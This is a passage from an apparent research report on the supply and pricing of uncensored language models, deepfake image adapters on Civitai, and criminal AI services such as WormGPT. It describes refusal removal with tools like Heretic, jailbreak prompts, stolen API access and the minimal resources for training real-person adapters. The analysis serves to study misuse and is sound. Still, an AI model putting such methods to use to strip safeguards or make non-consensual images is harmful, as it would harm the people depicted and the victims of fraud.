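Downloads are even more concentrated than uploads. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts received 85.8% of the 43.1 million downloads. Compressed copies made up 47.5% of repositories but just 10.1% of downloads. The download share probably understates their popularity, since the study treated a model as uncompressed unless its page said otherwise, and one account, mradermacher, had 21.5% of all downloads.

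The uncensored models' 43.1 million downloads were not much more than the 38.4 million of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *The ATOM Report* (2026) followed about 1,500 prominent open language models and recorded more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. The uncensored models' total is about 1.4% of that, though the two studies cover different periods.

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, which implies about 179 million in all, four times as many as Sokhansanj counted. Much of the difference arises because they include models that never had safeguards. Mistral-7B, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral, tops their list with nearly 20 million downloads, but developers train base models for all sorts of purposes. The ten most-downloaded entries, most of them ordinary models of this kind, make up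 about 47% of the implied total. One has only about 125 million weights, too few for any demanding task. The total therefore doesn't measure demand for uncensored models, let alone criminal demand.

Some modified models are nonetheless very popular. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed 2.77 million downloads for one uncensored version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6. The number of users may be smaller, because one person may download the same model again for every new machine or rented server.

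### How many there are in 2026

WYSU reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models with their refusals edited out, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that by July, more than 6,500 models had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. 10a Labs had counted more in March because it also searched for many other terms and included compressed copies under any name.

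| Source | Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Uncensored models, including base models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories found by keyword |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and 178 datasets, all published since January 2024 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models with refusals edited out |
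| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged as having no safeguards |

Production has clearly sped up, although these figures can't be combined into a single trend. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, by which time a tool called Heretic had automated the work. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. An AI model did the sorting for this study and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the size of the increase.

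Uncensored models are still a small share of the models on Hugging Face. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for about $12.9 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive reported in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the hub had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Even the highest count of uncensored models in the table is about 0.4% of that model total.

A few uploaders openly state what their models are for. Stokel-Walker found several models marketed for offensive hacking, including one whose makers say they tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The company took down one such model in early October but left others up, and did not answer questions about why it treated them differently. Security professionals also do offensive work, with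 permission, so marketing a model for this purpose does not prove criminal intent, though it does make it harder for the uploader to claim ignorance.

### From the hub to an application

Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, used models that others had modified. Mistral and Meta released two open-weight models, which the maker of the Dolphin family fine-tuned into uncensored versions. Another account, QuantFactory, compressed those versions, and Muah.AI then offered them to its customers as "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Lin and colleagues identified the original models from discussions among the service's users and concluded that Muah.AI had changed the names to hide where the models came from.

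To find more such services, the researchers began with 853 websites that advertised uncensored AI, narrowed them to 188 that seemed to generate uncensored text, and could identify the underlying models at 65. Of these, 52 used a total of 98 different uncensored open models. Most of the 52 charge their users, and 18 of them offered the same model, MythoMax-L2-13b.

Of the 52 sites, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 offered general uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered explicit storytelling, with some sites offering more than one. Lin and colleagues classify the role-play, storytelling and hacking help as malicious, though in many countries an adult may legally read or write sexual fiction with a chatbot. More seriously, about 78% of the role-play sites had characters with which users could act out child sexual abuse, which is illegal in some countries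 even as text. Muah.AI has rules against this and has begun to remove such characters, but users have tried to get around the rules by describing an adult who plays a child.

The researchers also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 229 open-source applications built on uncensored models. Most were general tools for people to run on their own computers. The researchers judged 14 of the applications to be malicious. Of these, 11 were for role-play and 3 were for storytelling, and none was a hacking tool. Not all of the malicious applications were sexual, since one of them, HitlerGPT, imitates Hitler's speeches and writings.

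10a Labs later found 1,643 such projects and classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The rise from 6% does not prove that criminal use has grown. People reviewed the earlier projects, while an AI model sorted the later ones, and its "malicious" class ranged from fraud and malware to any content that deliberately exploits the lack of safeguards. The collection included nine dedicated malware generators. People who built malicious applications typically added instructions and an interface to an available model without modifying the model itself.

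These builders don't necessarily get their models from Hugging Face either. Of the projects, 43% mention Ollama, a program for running models at home with its own model library, and only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Models from the Dolphin family powered 30% of the projects, largely because they were easy to install through Ollama. New projects began to multiply in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new uncensored models. Evidently inconvenience, rather than a shortage of models, had been holding the builders back.

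Hosted services have also become easier to find. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that gives access to many companies' models. Featherless' *best uncensored ai models 2026*, a page by a company that runs open models for customers, lists 781 models under its "uncensored" filter. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* sends each request to one of several independent firms that run models edited to remove refusals. OpenRouter may be more selective than these specialists, so the difference may not all be due to growth.

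Some companies market modified models to respectable customers. Abliteration advertises to security testers, content moderation teams and defence contractors on its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. Its latest product is a modified version of GLM-5.3, released within weeks of the original from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), the model still will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The report also quotes an investor who fears a "grey market" in unlocked models for companies.

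### Copies on other hubs

Lin and colleagues searched five other hubs for the 11,598 models in their study and found 3,826 of them (33%). OpenCSG had 2,473, ModelScope 1,670, Kaggle 83, John Snow Labs 78 and WiseModel one, with some models on more than one hub. The models' pages on these hubs listed Hugging Face as the source.

Smaller hubs often import models from Hugging Face to enlarge their collections, so many of these copies probably weren't made to avoid a ban. But a third of the models would still be available if Hugging Face deleted its copies and the other hubs did nothing. OpenCSG and WiseModel promised to improve their services in response to the researchers' findings.

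Other people copy models because they expect deletions. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, describes a members-only site that distributes open models through BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another instead of from a central server. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that has only one copy. At the end of November 2026 the public catalogue had 33 items, 23 of them edited to remove refusals. The 30 repositories that the 33 items came from were all still on Hugging Face the next day. So far the archive is tiny and preserves nothing that has disappeared, but it already holds copies of some models in case they are deleted.

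### Supply chain or community?

Few uploaded models can be traced to a public application. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) examined about 2.56 million models of all kinds on Hugging Face and could link only 2.24% to a public application on the same site. The 98 models that Lin and colleagues found behind 52 websites are less than 1% of the uncensored models they identified. Neither figure includes private use, and one model can serve any number of offenders, so the number of uploads is a poor measure of the amount of crime.

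Direct evidence of criminal interest is limited. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted applications, and the others recommended models or explained how to run them at home. One product, WormGPT, was advertised as using GPT-J-6B, an ordinary early model that didn't need uncensoring. WYSU reports that when a member of a cybercrime forum wanted to use AI for scam calls, another recommended Heretic. An offender who takes that advice needs the hub only for an unmodified model, which might come straight from its developer.

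Most of the uploaders appear to be hobbyists with their own motives. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR that very few companies decide what AI may say, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals from models, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about models modified this way. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, argues that determined criminals could modify models themselves, but that offering modified models to everyone is a different matter.

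Licences are a better guide than motives to the relationship between the websites and the uploaders. The licences of a quarter of the 98 models behind the websites forbid commercial use, yet 25 of the 52 sites were using one of those models. If the sites were the uploaders' customers, they would probably have permission. Instead, they seem to be taking free work against its makers' wishes. The sites don't depend entirely on that work, since 71% of them also offered censored or closed models, such as GPT-4o.

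In one exception, Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from the maker of the Dolphin family. Other users then uploaded 73 further versions of it to Hugging Face. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use this model or the company's service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT. A specialist took an order from a business, as the supplier test requires, but the business was legal, and whoever built the imitation could use the model without dealing with the person who made it.

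On this evidence, language models on Hugging Face come from an open-source community, and criminal services also use them. The hub is therefore part of those services' supply chain in the loose sense that the maker of a web server is. But none of these studies found a criminal service that paid a model maker, or a maker who regularly worked for one. Model makers and criminal services divide the labour, but without the trade between specialists that defines a crimeware market. If there is a market, it must be further downstream, between the people who run the services and their customers.

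## Is there a market for image adapters that depict real people?

Civitai's bounties are the closest thing on the hubs to crime-as-a-service, because buyers and makers deal with each other. From late 2023, users could post a bounty for an adapter that reproduces a particular person's face. Criminal services that use uncensored language models mostly get them for free, without dealing with the people who made them.

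### From request to payment

The person who posts a bounty, whom Civitai calls a supporter, writes a title and description, sets a deadline and usually adds example images. The supporter offers a reward in Buzz, the site's virtual currency, which costs $1 per 1,000 Buzz. Other users compete to submit the best entry, and the supporter can reward one or more entries. Of the bounties that Ghosh and colleagues collected, 84% ended with an award and 14% expired.

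The supporter decides what gets made and pays for it. The makers gather photographs and train the adapter, but only winners get the reward. Civitai hosts the files, runs the currency and sets the rules. The companies behind Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open-weight image models, did the most expensive work before anyone posted a bounty, when they trained the models that the adapters modify.

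Salad, a company that sells Buzz through its online storefront, recommends bounties to people who lack the "time or knowledge" to do something themselves. Users can also spend Buzz to train an adapter on Civitai's own computers, so those with some patience don't need someone else to make one.

Many early bounty winners were probably working for credit to spend on Civitai rather than for money. At first, only selected creators could exchange the Buzz they earned for money, according to Civitai's announcement of a wider programme. Civitai's *Blue Buzz Adjustments* distinguishes yellow Buzz, which users can buy and trade for services such as bounties, from blue Buzz, which they get for signing up or watching advertisements and can't transfer or cash out.

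Makers can also charge for adapters that nobody ordered. Civitai's *Introducing Early Access* describes a scheme in which users pay Buzz to get a new adapter early, and the maker keeps all the Buzz. After a limited time, the adapter becomes free to everyone.

### What people asked for

Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 public bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. Of these, 2,984 (62%) were for a LoRA adapter and 1,475 (30%) were for finished images. An adapter is worth more to the supporter than an image because it can produce any number of images. Other people can also use it if the maker or supporter shares it.

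The researchers classed a bounty as explicit if any of its example images was rated R or above on Civitai's scale, which runs from PG to XXX. This covered 43% of bounties. They then used an AI model to find requests for explicit content in the text of the remaining bounties, which raised the share to 48%. Explicit requests passed half of the weekly total by September 2024 and continued to rise. Not all of them were sexual, since an R rating also covers graphic violence, but 17% of all bounties had at least one image rated XXX.

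The most active 20% of supporters posted about half of the bounties. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone posts the same number of bounties and approaches 1 if one person posts nearly all of them, was 0.37 for explicit bounties, 0.41 for the others and 0.45 for those that asked for a real person. These figures are fairly low, so demand did not depend on a handful of customers. If Civitai had banned the most active 20% of those requesting real people, 44% of the bounties for real people would have remained. The study did not measure concentration among the makers.

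### Requests for real people

The researchers use "deepfake" for any generated media that depicts an identifiable real person, sexual or not. They found 323 deepfake bounties, about 7% of the total. The subject was a woman in 289 of them (about 90%) and a man in 31. Most subjects were actors, followed by much smaller groups such as influencers and adult performers.

Some bounties were for people who were not famous. When the bounty feature was new, 404 Media found one for a private person with no significant public presence online. The subject of another, an Instagram influencer, told the reporters that she was "very afraid" of what this could become and did not know what she could do about it. In four cases the supporter claimed to be the person depicted or that person's spouse. One made this claim only after other users questioned the ethics of the request, and nobody could check whether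 it was true.

Only 24 of the 323 bounties were explicit. This is probably an undercount. The AI model refused to process the explicit images, so the researchers could give it only the titles and descriptions of those bounties, and it would have missed any request that identified its subject only by a photograph. The "explicit" label is also based on what the supporter posted, so it doesn't show how anyone used the result. Some of the people behind the other 299 requests may have wanted sexual images, and others may not have.

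Civitai displayed a notice on some of these bounties saying that the site allowed only non-sexual images of real people for non-commercial use, and that the person depicted could ask for the bounty's removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-explicit deepfake bounties but only 58% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones, where it mattered more. The second figure is imprecise because the sample is small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The notice could help only people who knew that someone had posted a bounty on them.

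In August 2024, Civitai banned all bounties for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests continued, but they do not compare the numbers before and after the ban.

### Adapters that nobody ordered

Bounties account for very few of the adapters that depict real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used Civitai's API to find every model tagged "Celebrity". It counted 34,439 by the end of 2024, 80% of which had a LoRA tag. Even if each of the 323 bounties had produced several adapters, they would account for only a few percent of this total.

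Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached almost the same number by a different method. They collected details of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models published on Civitai from November 2022 to December 2024. Of the models, 221,304 were adapters, and 33,804 of those (15%) were flagged on the site as imitations of real people. They used AI models to extract names from the file titles, then merged duplicates and removed entries they could not identify, which left 16,078 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers were the second largest among women.

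Both counts depend on what uploaders chose to disclose. Wagner and Cetinic found uploaders disguising names by replacing letters with similar-looking numbers or symbols. According to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), hubs moderate adapters largely by their descriptions, tags and sample images, none of which has to reveal what an adapter can do. The true number is therefore probably higher.

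Users had downloaded the 34,439 models 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models derived from Stable Diffusion or Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of these depicted women. Nearly all were on Civitai, and fewer than 200 were on Hugging Face, whose rules forbid depicting people without their consent. New uploads increased sharply in August 2024, when Flux was released, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

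The people who make these adapters resemble the hobbyists who modify language models. Hawkins and colleagues found 2,804 makers, half of whom had uploaded only one adapter of a real person, while a single user had uploaded 975. Tips for all these adapters came to almost 1.5 million Buzz (roughly $1,500), or about 4 cents per adapter, so most makers were evidently not doing it for the money. Status may have been a stronger motive, since Civitai ran what Wagner and Cetinic describe as a "celebrity-creator leaderboard".

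### Twenty photographs and a quarter of an hour

According to Hawkins and colleagues, a person can train an adapter that depicts a real person in about 15 minutes, with as few as 20 photographs and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. These figures come from model descriptions and online tutorials, only one of which advertised the 15-minute training time. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images with the adapters, so they could not say how good an adapter trained with these minimum resources would be. Some of the most popular adapters used around 200 photographs.

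People who pay Civitai to train an adapter don't need an expensive gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a figure of 868,069 adapters trained on Civitai per month, from a case study by Runpod, which rents out computers for AI. That would be about four times the number users had published on the site in its first two years. If the figure is anywhere near correct, people keep most of the adapters they train to themselves, and studies of public files miss them. Most of these adapters probably have nothing to do with real people, since anime is the most common theme on the site.

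### When does an adapter become part of a crime?

The images made with an adapter of someone's face depend on the request and on the full image model that the user loads with it. The adapter itself is not a picture and is not necessarily sexual. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai with the single words "woman" and "man". The women in the resulting images were mostly naked, while the men often wore professional clothes. With models like these, an adapter trained only on red-carpet photographs could easily produce a nude image.

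At the time, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people on its site, but it allowed adapters that depicted them as long as the sample pictures advertising the adapter were not explicit. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "nude", but 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many makers avoided stating a purpose that would have broken the rules. This is plausible, but we can't tell from tags or downloads how many people made sexual images, let alone how many shared them.

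The law mostly applies after an image has been made. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, reviews several recent statutes. Italy made it a crime in October 2025 to distribute a deepfake, but the authorities act only if the victim complains. Shultz notes that this law targets the person who spreads the image, not the tools used to make it. The French and Australian laws of 2024 and the American Take It Down Act of 2025 also apply only after an image exists and somebody has found it. Britain also began by banning distribution, and in early 2025 its government announced plans to criminalize creating sexual deepfakes as well.

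In many places, someone who trains an adapter of an actress commits no crime, even if a customer later uses it to commit one. Whether the customer breaks the law may depend on the country, whether the picture is sexual, and whether the customer shares it. Non-sexual portraits and parodies are often legal. Many countries ban making or possessing sexual images of children, even if they are never shared. Breaking a hub's rules is not necessarily a crime, and most of the evidence about Civitai concerns its rules.

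Shultz checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women, or one in 14 of the female members, and nine men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Countries with laws specifically against deepfakes did no better than the others, which Shultz attributes to poor enforcement. The audit does not show how many of the images involved an adapter.

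### Specialists working for six dollars

Bounties partly pass the supplier test because the customer pays a stranger with a particular skill to do the work. But specialists in a crimeware market also sell to one another, and none of the studies of Civitai identifies a supporter who used a commissioned adapter to run a business. Most supporters may have only wanted the pictures, although the data can't rule out resale.

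The rewards were small, averaging $6.00 for explicit bounties and $5.30 for the others. They totaled about $27,300, or less than $1,800 a month, which is close to what hacking tools earned on the eight anonymous markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied. Ghosh and colleagues do not give a separate average for deepfakes, but if those bounties paid about as much as the rest, the 323 of them were worth less than $2,000 in total.

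Ghosh and colleagues call their totals lower bounds, because comments on the bounties suggest that some supporters also paid makers unofficially. The totals may also be too high, since they match the averages only if they include bounties that expired. Even with both problems corrected, the trade is unlikely to be large.

The bounties fail the price test, which is whether a standard product has a going rate. The standard deviation of the rewards was over $10, larger than the average, so there must have been many very small rewards and a few much larger ones. The supporter sets the reward and the makers compete on quality, so no seller undercuts another. The product is also highly specific, since an adapter of one person is useless to somebody who wants another.

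According to van Wegberg and colleagues' theory, both buyer and seller should want safeguards in a trade this specific, but with only $6 at stake, neither has much to lose. Custom listings on the anonymous markets earned about $900 each. Civitai has a newer option that lets buyers hire a chosen creator directly, with the payment held in escrow. It might suit more expensive work, but it is too recent for any of these studies to cover.

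Free adapters also keep prices down. The site already had adapters of about 16,000 people, so anybody who wanted one of a well-known actress could probably download it. A bounty made more sense for somebody hobbyists had overlooked, or for a better likeness than the free versions offered. This could make the small paid trade more harmful than its size suggests, because adapters of less famous people are less likely to have been made without a reward. The researchers did not check how many of the 323 subjects already had an adapter.

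Bounties pass the skill test for only one stage, training the adapter. The supporter needs no knowledge of training, but someone who receives an adapter still has to load it into an image generator and write a request. Graphical programs have made that fairly easy. Training had also become easy, so many supporters were probably paying for convenience. The larger drop in the skill required came earlier, when image models such as Stable Diffusion became available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) points out that people who made sexual deepfakes before then relied on face-swapping software that took considerable expertise.

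People could already buy custom deepfakes before Civitai. MrDeepFakes, a website that closed in May 2025, limited its content to celebrities and charged for customised work. Civitai was new in letting customers order a reusable tool.

### Requests without rewards

People also fulfil requests for free. Cui and colleagues studied a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where users post photographs of people and others turn them into sexual images. In 41 days in early 2026, they collected 80,366 posts and identified 24,105 such images and videos. As on Civitai, a small group produced much of the material, and its most prolific member made 780 items. These providers also taught newcomers and encouraged people to make more requests.

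The subjects were different, however. Of the images and videos, 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities, and requests for such people outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one. An AI model classified who was a celebrity and was right in 88 of 100 test cases, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but classification errors are less likely to account for the large gap in requests.

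The trade in adapters that depict real people is mainly in famous women's faces. *It Takes a Forum* (Butler, 2026) found 156 adapters (LoRA files) on 4chan between June and November 2025, which depicted 141 women, all of them celebrities. Cui and colleagues likewise report that the fine-tuned models shared on the board overwhelmingly depict famous women. Making an adapter requires a set of photographs, and the result is most useful to strangers who want the same face. People who target someone they know, such as a classmate or colleague, increasingly use tools that don't need an adapter of that person. They can upload a single photograph to a "nudification" service or animate it with an open video model. One family of such models, Wan, produced two-thirds of the videos on the board.

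## What do criminal AI services charge when the models are free?

Copying a model costs almost nothing, so competition should push the price of a copy towards zero. Yet some sellers who build on free models ask for about $100 a month. As with Zeus subscriptions, customers may be paying for hosting, updates and support. They may also want anonymity, an account they could not open themselves, or a well-known brand.

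Prices can help show what customers are paying for. If they pay for computing power, fees should rise with use and fall as computing gets cheaper. If they pay for convenience, the fee can't stay far above the value of the time the service saves them. If they pay for a brand name, similar products may sell at very different prices.

### Fourteen services in 2023

The most detailed prices date from the first year after ChatGPT's release. For *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground markets and forums for terms related to language models. Among 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023, they found only 25 for services that offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Eleven sellers posted these 25 listings, which advertised 14 services.

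The study's 212 services also include 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where users can publish their own chatbots. The projects on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots on the site. Much of the demand therefore went to free products.

The researchers identified eight underlying models: four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two that were open-weight. Only two of the 198 free projects ran on open-weight models. Nearly all the free projects relied on jailbreak prompts, which are instructions that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. Of the seven paid services whose model the researchers could identify, one ran on an open-weight model and six ran on OpenAI models, so most of these sellers needed nothing from a model hub in 2023. Three of the six used GPT-3.5, two of them with a jailbreak prompt,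 and the other three used older OpenAI models that lacked such safeguards.

The table shows what the seven services cost. The last column shows how often they responded to requests for malicious code with code that would compile, the least a buyer would need.

| Service | Price | Underlying model | Responses with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---:|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% |
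| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% |
| WolfGPT | $150, fixed price | Davinci-002 | 52% |
| Evil-GPT | $10, fixed price | Davinci-003 | 57% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (open-weight) | 21% |

Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and performance. BadGPT cost the most per month but did worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. Of the two services that charged by the message, DarkGPT cost about 1.6 cents and ran on a model that OpenAI charged for. FreedomGPT cost 10 cents a message, produced working code a third as often, and ran on a model that was free to download, so its customers were clearly paying for more than computing power.

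The other services with monthly fees cost from $80 to $199. The researchers argue that this is cheap by the standards of conventional malware, but they compare it with only one product, a worm called Charybdis that sold for $399. Two months of the most expensive AI service, BLACKHATGPT, would have cost almost as much, and the worm's buyer gets finished malware. On the eight anonymous markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, the median price of malware was $5.45. There is therefore little evidence that AI services undercut malware sellers.

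Some sellers took payment and delivered nothing. Lin and colleagues successfully paid for ten services but received only seven. WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT never sent access, though their websites promised to email it automatically. The team obtained two other services as free samples.

### What WormGPT earned

WormGPT was the best known of the 14. Its developer advertised it on Hack Forums in mid-2023 as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT, and claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J-6B, a free model from 2021, on malware and phishing templates. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that it cost about €60 to €100 a month and that a private version cost several thousand euros. Lin and colleagues recorded a price of €109 a month.

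They also found two cryptocurrency addresses that took payments for WormGPT. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, these addresses received 84 payments totaling $28,325, or nearly $16,000 a month. That is about seven times the average monthly revenue of all the hacking tools that van Wegberg and colleagues counted on eight markets, although those markets were poorly suited to selling subscriptions.

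The service probably had few customers, at most 84 if nobody paid on behalf of others. The average payment was $337, nearly three times the monthly fee, so some people must have bought more than a month's access. The 57 payments in Ethereum are harder to explain, because they averaged only $27, less than any monthly fee on record. The researchers say the amounts matched the service's prices, but don't list them.

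The total also measures only what the seller received. Forum members besides the researchers complained that they had paid for WormGPT and got nothing, so part of the $28,325 may have come from defrauding would-be criminals.

The developer soon closed the project and blamed the publicity. According to Hughes and colleagues, people who said they had developed a much-reported criminal chatbot made a similar complaint about the media in 2024. They said their product was just a chatbot without restrictions, and that anyone could get the same results from GPT-J-6B or a jailbroken ChatGPT. If that was true, their customers were paying for convenience and a well-known brand.

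### The name outlives the product

Most of the later price data comes from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe. Hughes and colleagues warn that such companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. The companies' screenshots of price lists are still useful, because a seller's asking price needs little interpretation.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the WormGPT 4 service in 2025. The service's sales campaign began around 27 September that year. Access cost $50 a month, $110 for three months, $175 a year or $220 for life. The service's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, though people could join without paying for the service.

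These prices are odd for a business that sells computing power. The advertisement promises unlimited use for life for $220, so a heavy user could soon cost the seller more than that. The seller may have very low running costs or be using somebody else's computers. Or it may not expect the service to last. Lifetime access costs only $45 more than a single year, which suggests that neither the seller nor the buyers put much value on access after the first year.

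Unit 42 also describes KawaiiGPT, a free competitor that its researchers usually had running in less than five minutes. KawaiiGPT's makers claim more than 500 registered users. WormGPT 4's sellers charge $50 a month, so they evidently think some people will pay despite the free alternative.

According to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Rapid7, there were many WormGPTs by June 2026, and the ones analysts had examined shared no code with the original. They were often just other companies' models, such as Grok or Mixtral, instructed to ignore their safeguards.

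Rapid7 also lists DarkGPT, EscapeGPT, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT, XXXGPT and BadGPT among the names on sale in 2026. When Lin and colleagues checked in March 2024, five of those six no longer worked. Three had failed because OpenAI retired the models they depended on, and the websites that hosted the other two were gone. Yet 24 of the 25 original listings were still up. Anyone now selling a product under one of these five names has either rebuilt the original or reused its name, and a listing doesn't prove that a product exists.

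Rapid7 calls many of these brands "scam-of-the-month" services, with entry-level memberships from a few dozen dollars, but says some really are uncensored. It also reports professional systems that cost thousands of dollars, supposedly for a reliable operator and connections to other criminal tools, such as phishing kits. Rapid7 treats these prices as a rough guide because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them.

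The usual fee for basic access seems to have fallen, from roughly $65–200 a month in 2023 to $50 in 2025 and a few dozen dollars in 2026. Either competition or cheaper computing could explain this. But different people collected these prices for different products, and most of the later prices are for services that nobody tested systematically.

### What users of uncensored chat pay for

Services for uncensored chat and sexual role-play work more like ordinary online businesses. In their 2025 study of websites that use uncensored models, Lin and colleagues found that 35% of the 52 sites sold credits, which customers use up with each request. Another 37% sold subscriptions, and the rest were free.

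Sites charged users for 87% of the closed models they offered, such as GPT-4o, but for only 64% of the censored open models and 59% of the uncensored ones. Operators normally have to pay a closed model's developer for each request and will pass that cost on to customers. The small difference between censored and uncensored open models suggests that sites did not treat the lack of refusals as a reason to charge. The study does not compare how much they charged.

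Muah.AI, the erotic role-play service, charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month for memberships, which came with features such as voice calls with the characters. Its more expensive tiers included GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, so customers who upgraded paid extra for more capable models, some of them closed, as well as for the free uncensored models from Hugging Face.

More than 14,000 people actively used Muah.AI. In its online discussions, 183 accounts had reported paying for a membership since September 2023. If all of them had paid the lowest fee in the same month, the service would have earned about $3,700 that month. Its true income was probably higher, since most customers have no reason to announce that they paid.

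### A dollar a picture

Sellers also charged for sexual images that a user with the right model could make at home. In the second quarter of 2023, Hughes and colleagues found a forum member offering to turn photographs of women into nude images. One picture cost $1, ten cost $8, 50 cost $40 and 90 cost $75, so the price per picture ranged from 80 cents to $1.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that tracking these prices over time could measure how well safeguards work. If mainstream image generators refuse to make these pictures, people who can't get round the refusals have to pay someone who can. If the refusals stop working, customers can make the pictures themselves, and sellers have to charge less. The going price should therefore have dropped in early 2026, when Grok made sexual images of real people for its users.

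The idea is sensible, but the price of a picture also includes the cost of making it, which could fall even if the safeguards stayed just as effective. Open models could also improve until buyers no longer cared what mainstream products blocked. A better measure would be the difference in price between a forbidden picture and a permitted one of similar quality. The one price list given, from 2023, can't show a trend.

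### Stolen and resold accounts

Offenders can also buy access to the best commercial models from third parties. The security company Rapid7 reports that criminals at the cheap end of the market often default to free tools and stolen accounts. *AI in the underground*, a report by the security company Sophos, describes sellers offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through API keys, codes that let a program use a model and bill an account for it. Two of these sellers were new to the forums, but other members soon endorsed them.

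Chavanne (2026), in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*, summarises a study by Okta, a company that sells login security. The study found black-market AI access selling for 70–90% less than the official prices. Thieves commonly get this access with infostealers, malware that copies saved logins and keys from a victim's browser. Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of login tokens that still worked, though many were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts, not specifically for AI.

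Other sellers collect free trials. One service, Poison Claude, reportedly used promotional credits from Amazon's cloud business to sell Anthropic's models at a discount. Okta's researchers saw almost 900 active users through a badly configured interface, about ten times the highest possible number of paying WormGPT customers in 2023.

The largest discount on record for AI access sold on the dark web is 97%. 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times interview, attributes the figure to Google's threat intelligence team. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost $200 a month, so at that discount one would cost $6. Because AI companies watch for misuse and close accounts, some sellers promise a free replacement if an account is banned. This guarantee helps strangers trade by putting part of the risk on the seller.

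These goods look more like components of a crimeware market than uncensored models do. One person can infect computers, another can sort the stolen logins, and a third can sell access by the month. The evidence doesn't show how often these are different people or who pays whom.

Many customers are not otherwise criminals. Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell to some countries, including Russia and China, so resellers supply customers there. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network that illegally sells access to leading American models in China. *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (Ведомости, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue from such unofficial buyers at up to $2.3 billion. Even a small fraction of that would far exceed the known income of any dark AI service.

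*Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026) reports that fraudsters have begun selling fake Claude accounts, and that Russians are overpaying for accounts that may not work. A subscription can therefore sell for more than the official price when the buyer has no legal way to get it, even though a stolen one can sell for far less.

### Subscribing or running a model yourself

Someone who wants an uncensored model can subscribe to a service or run a free model on a rented computer. Let F be the fee, h the hours of use, r the hourly rent of a suitable computer, and s the value of the time needed to set everything up. Subscribing is cheaper when

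F < h × r + s

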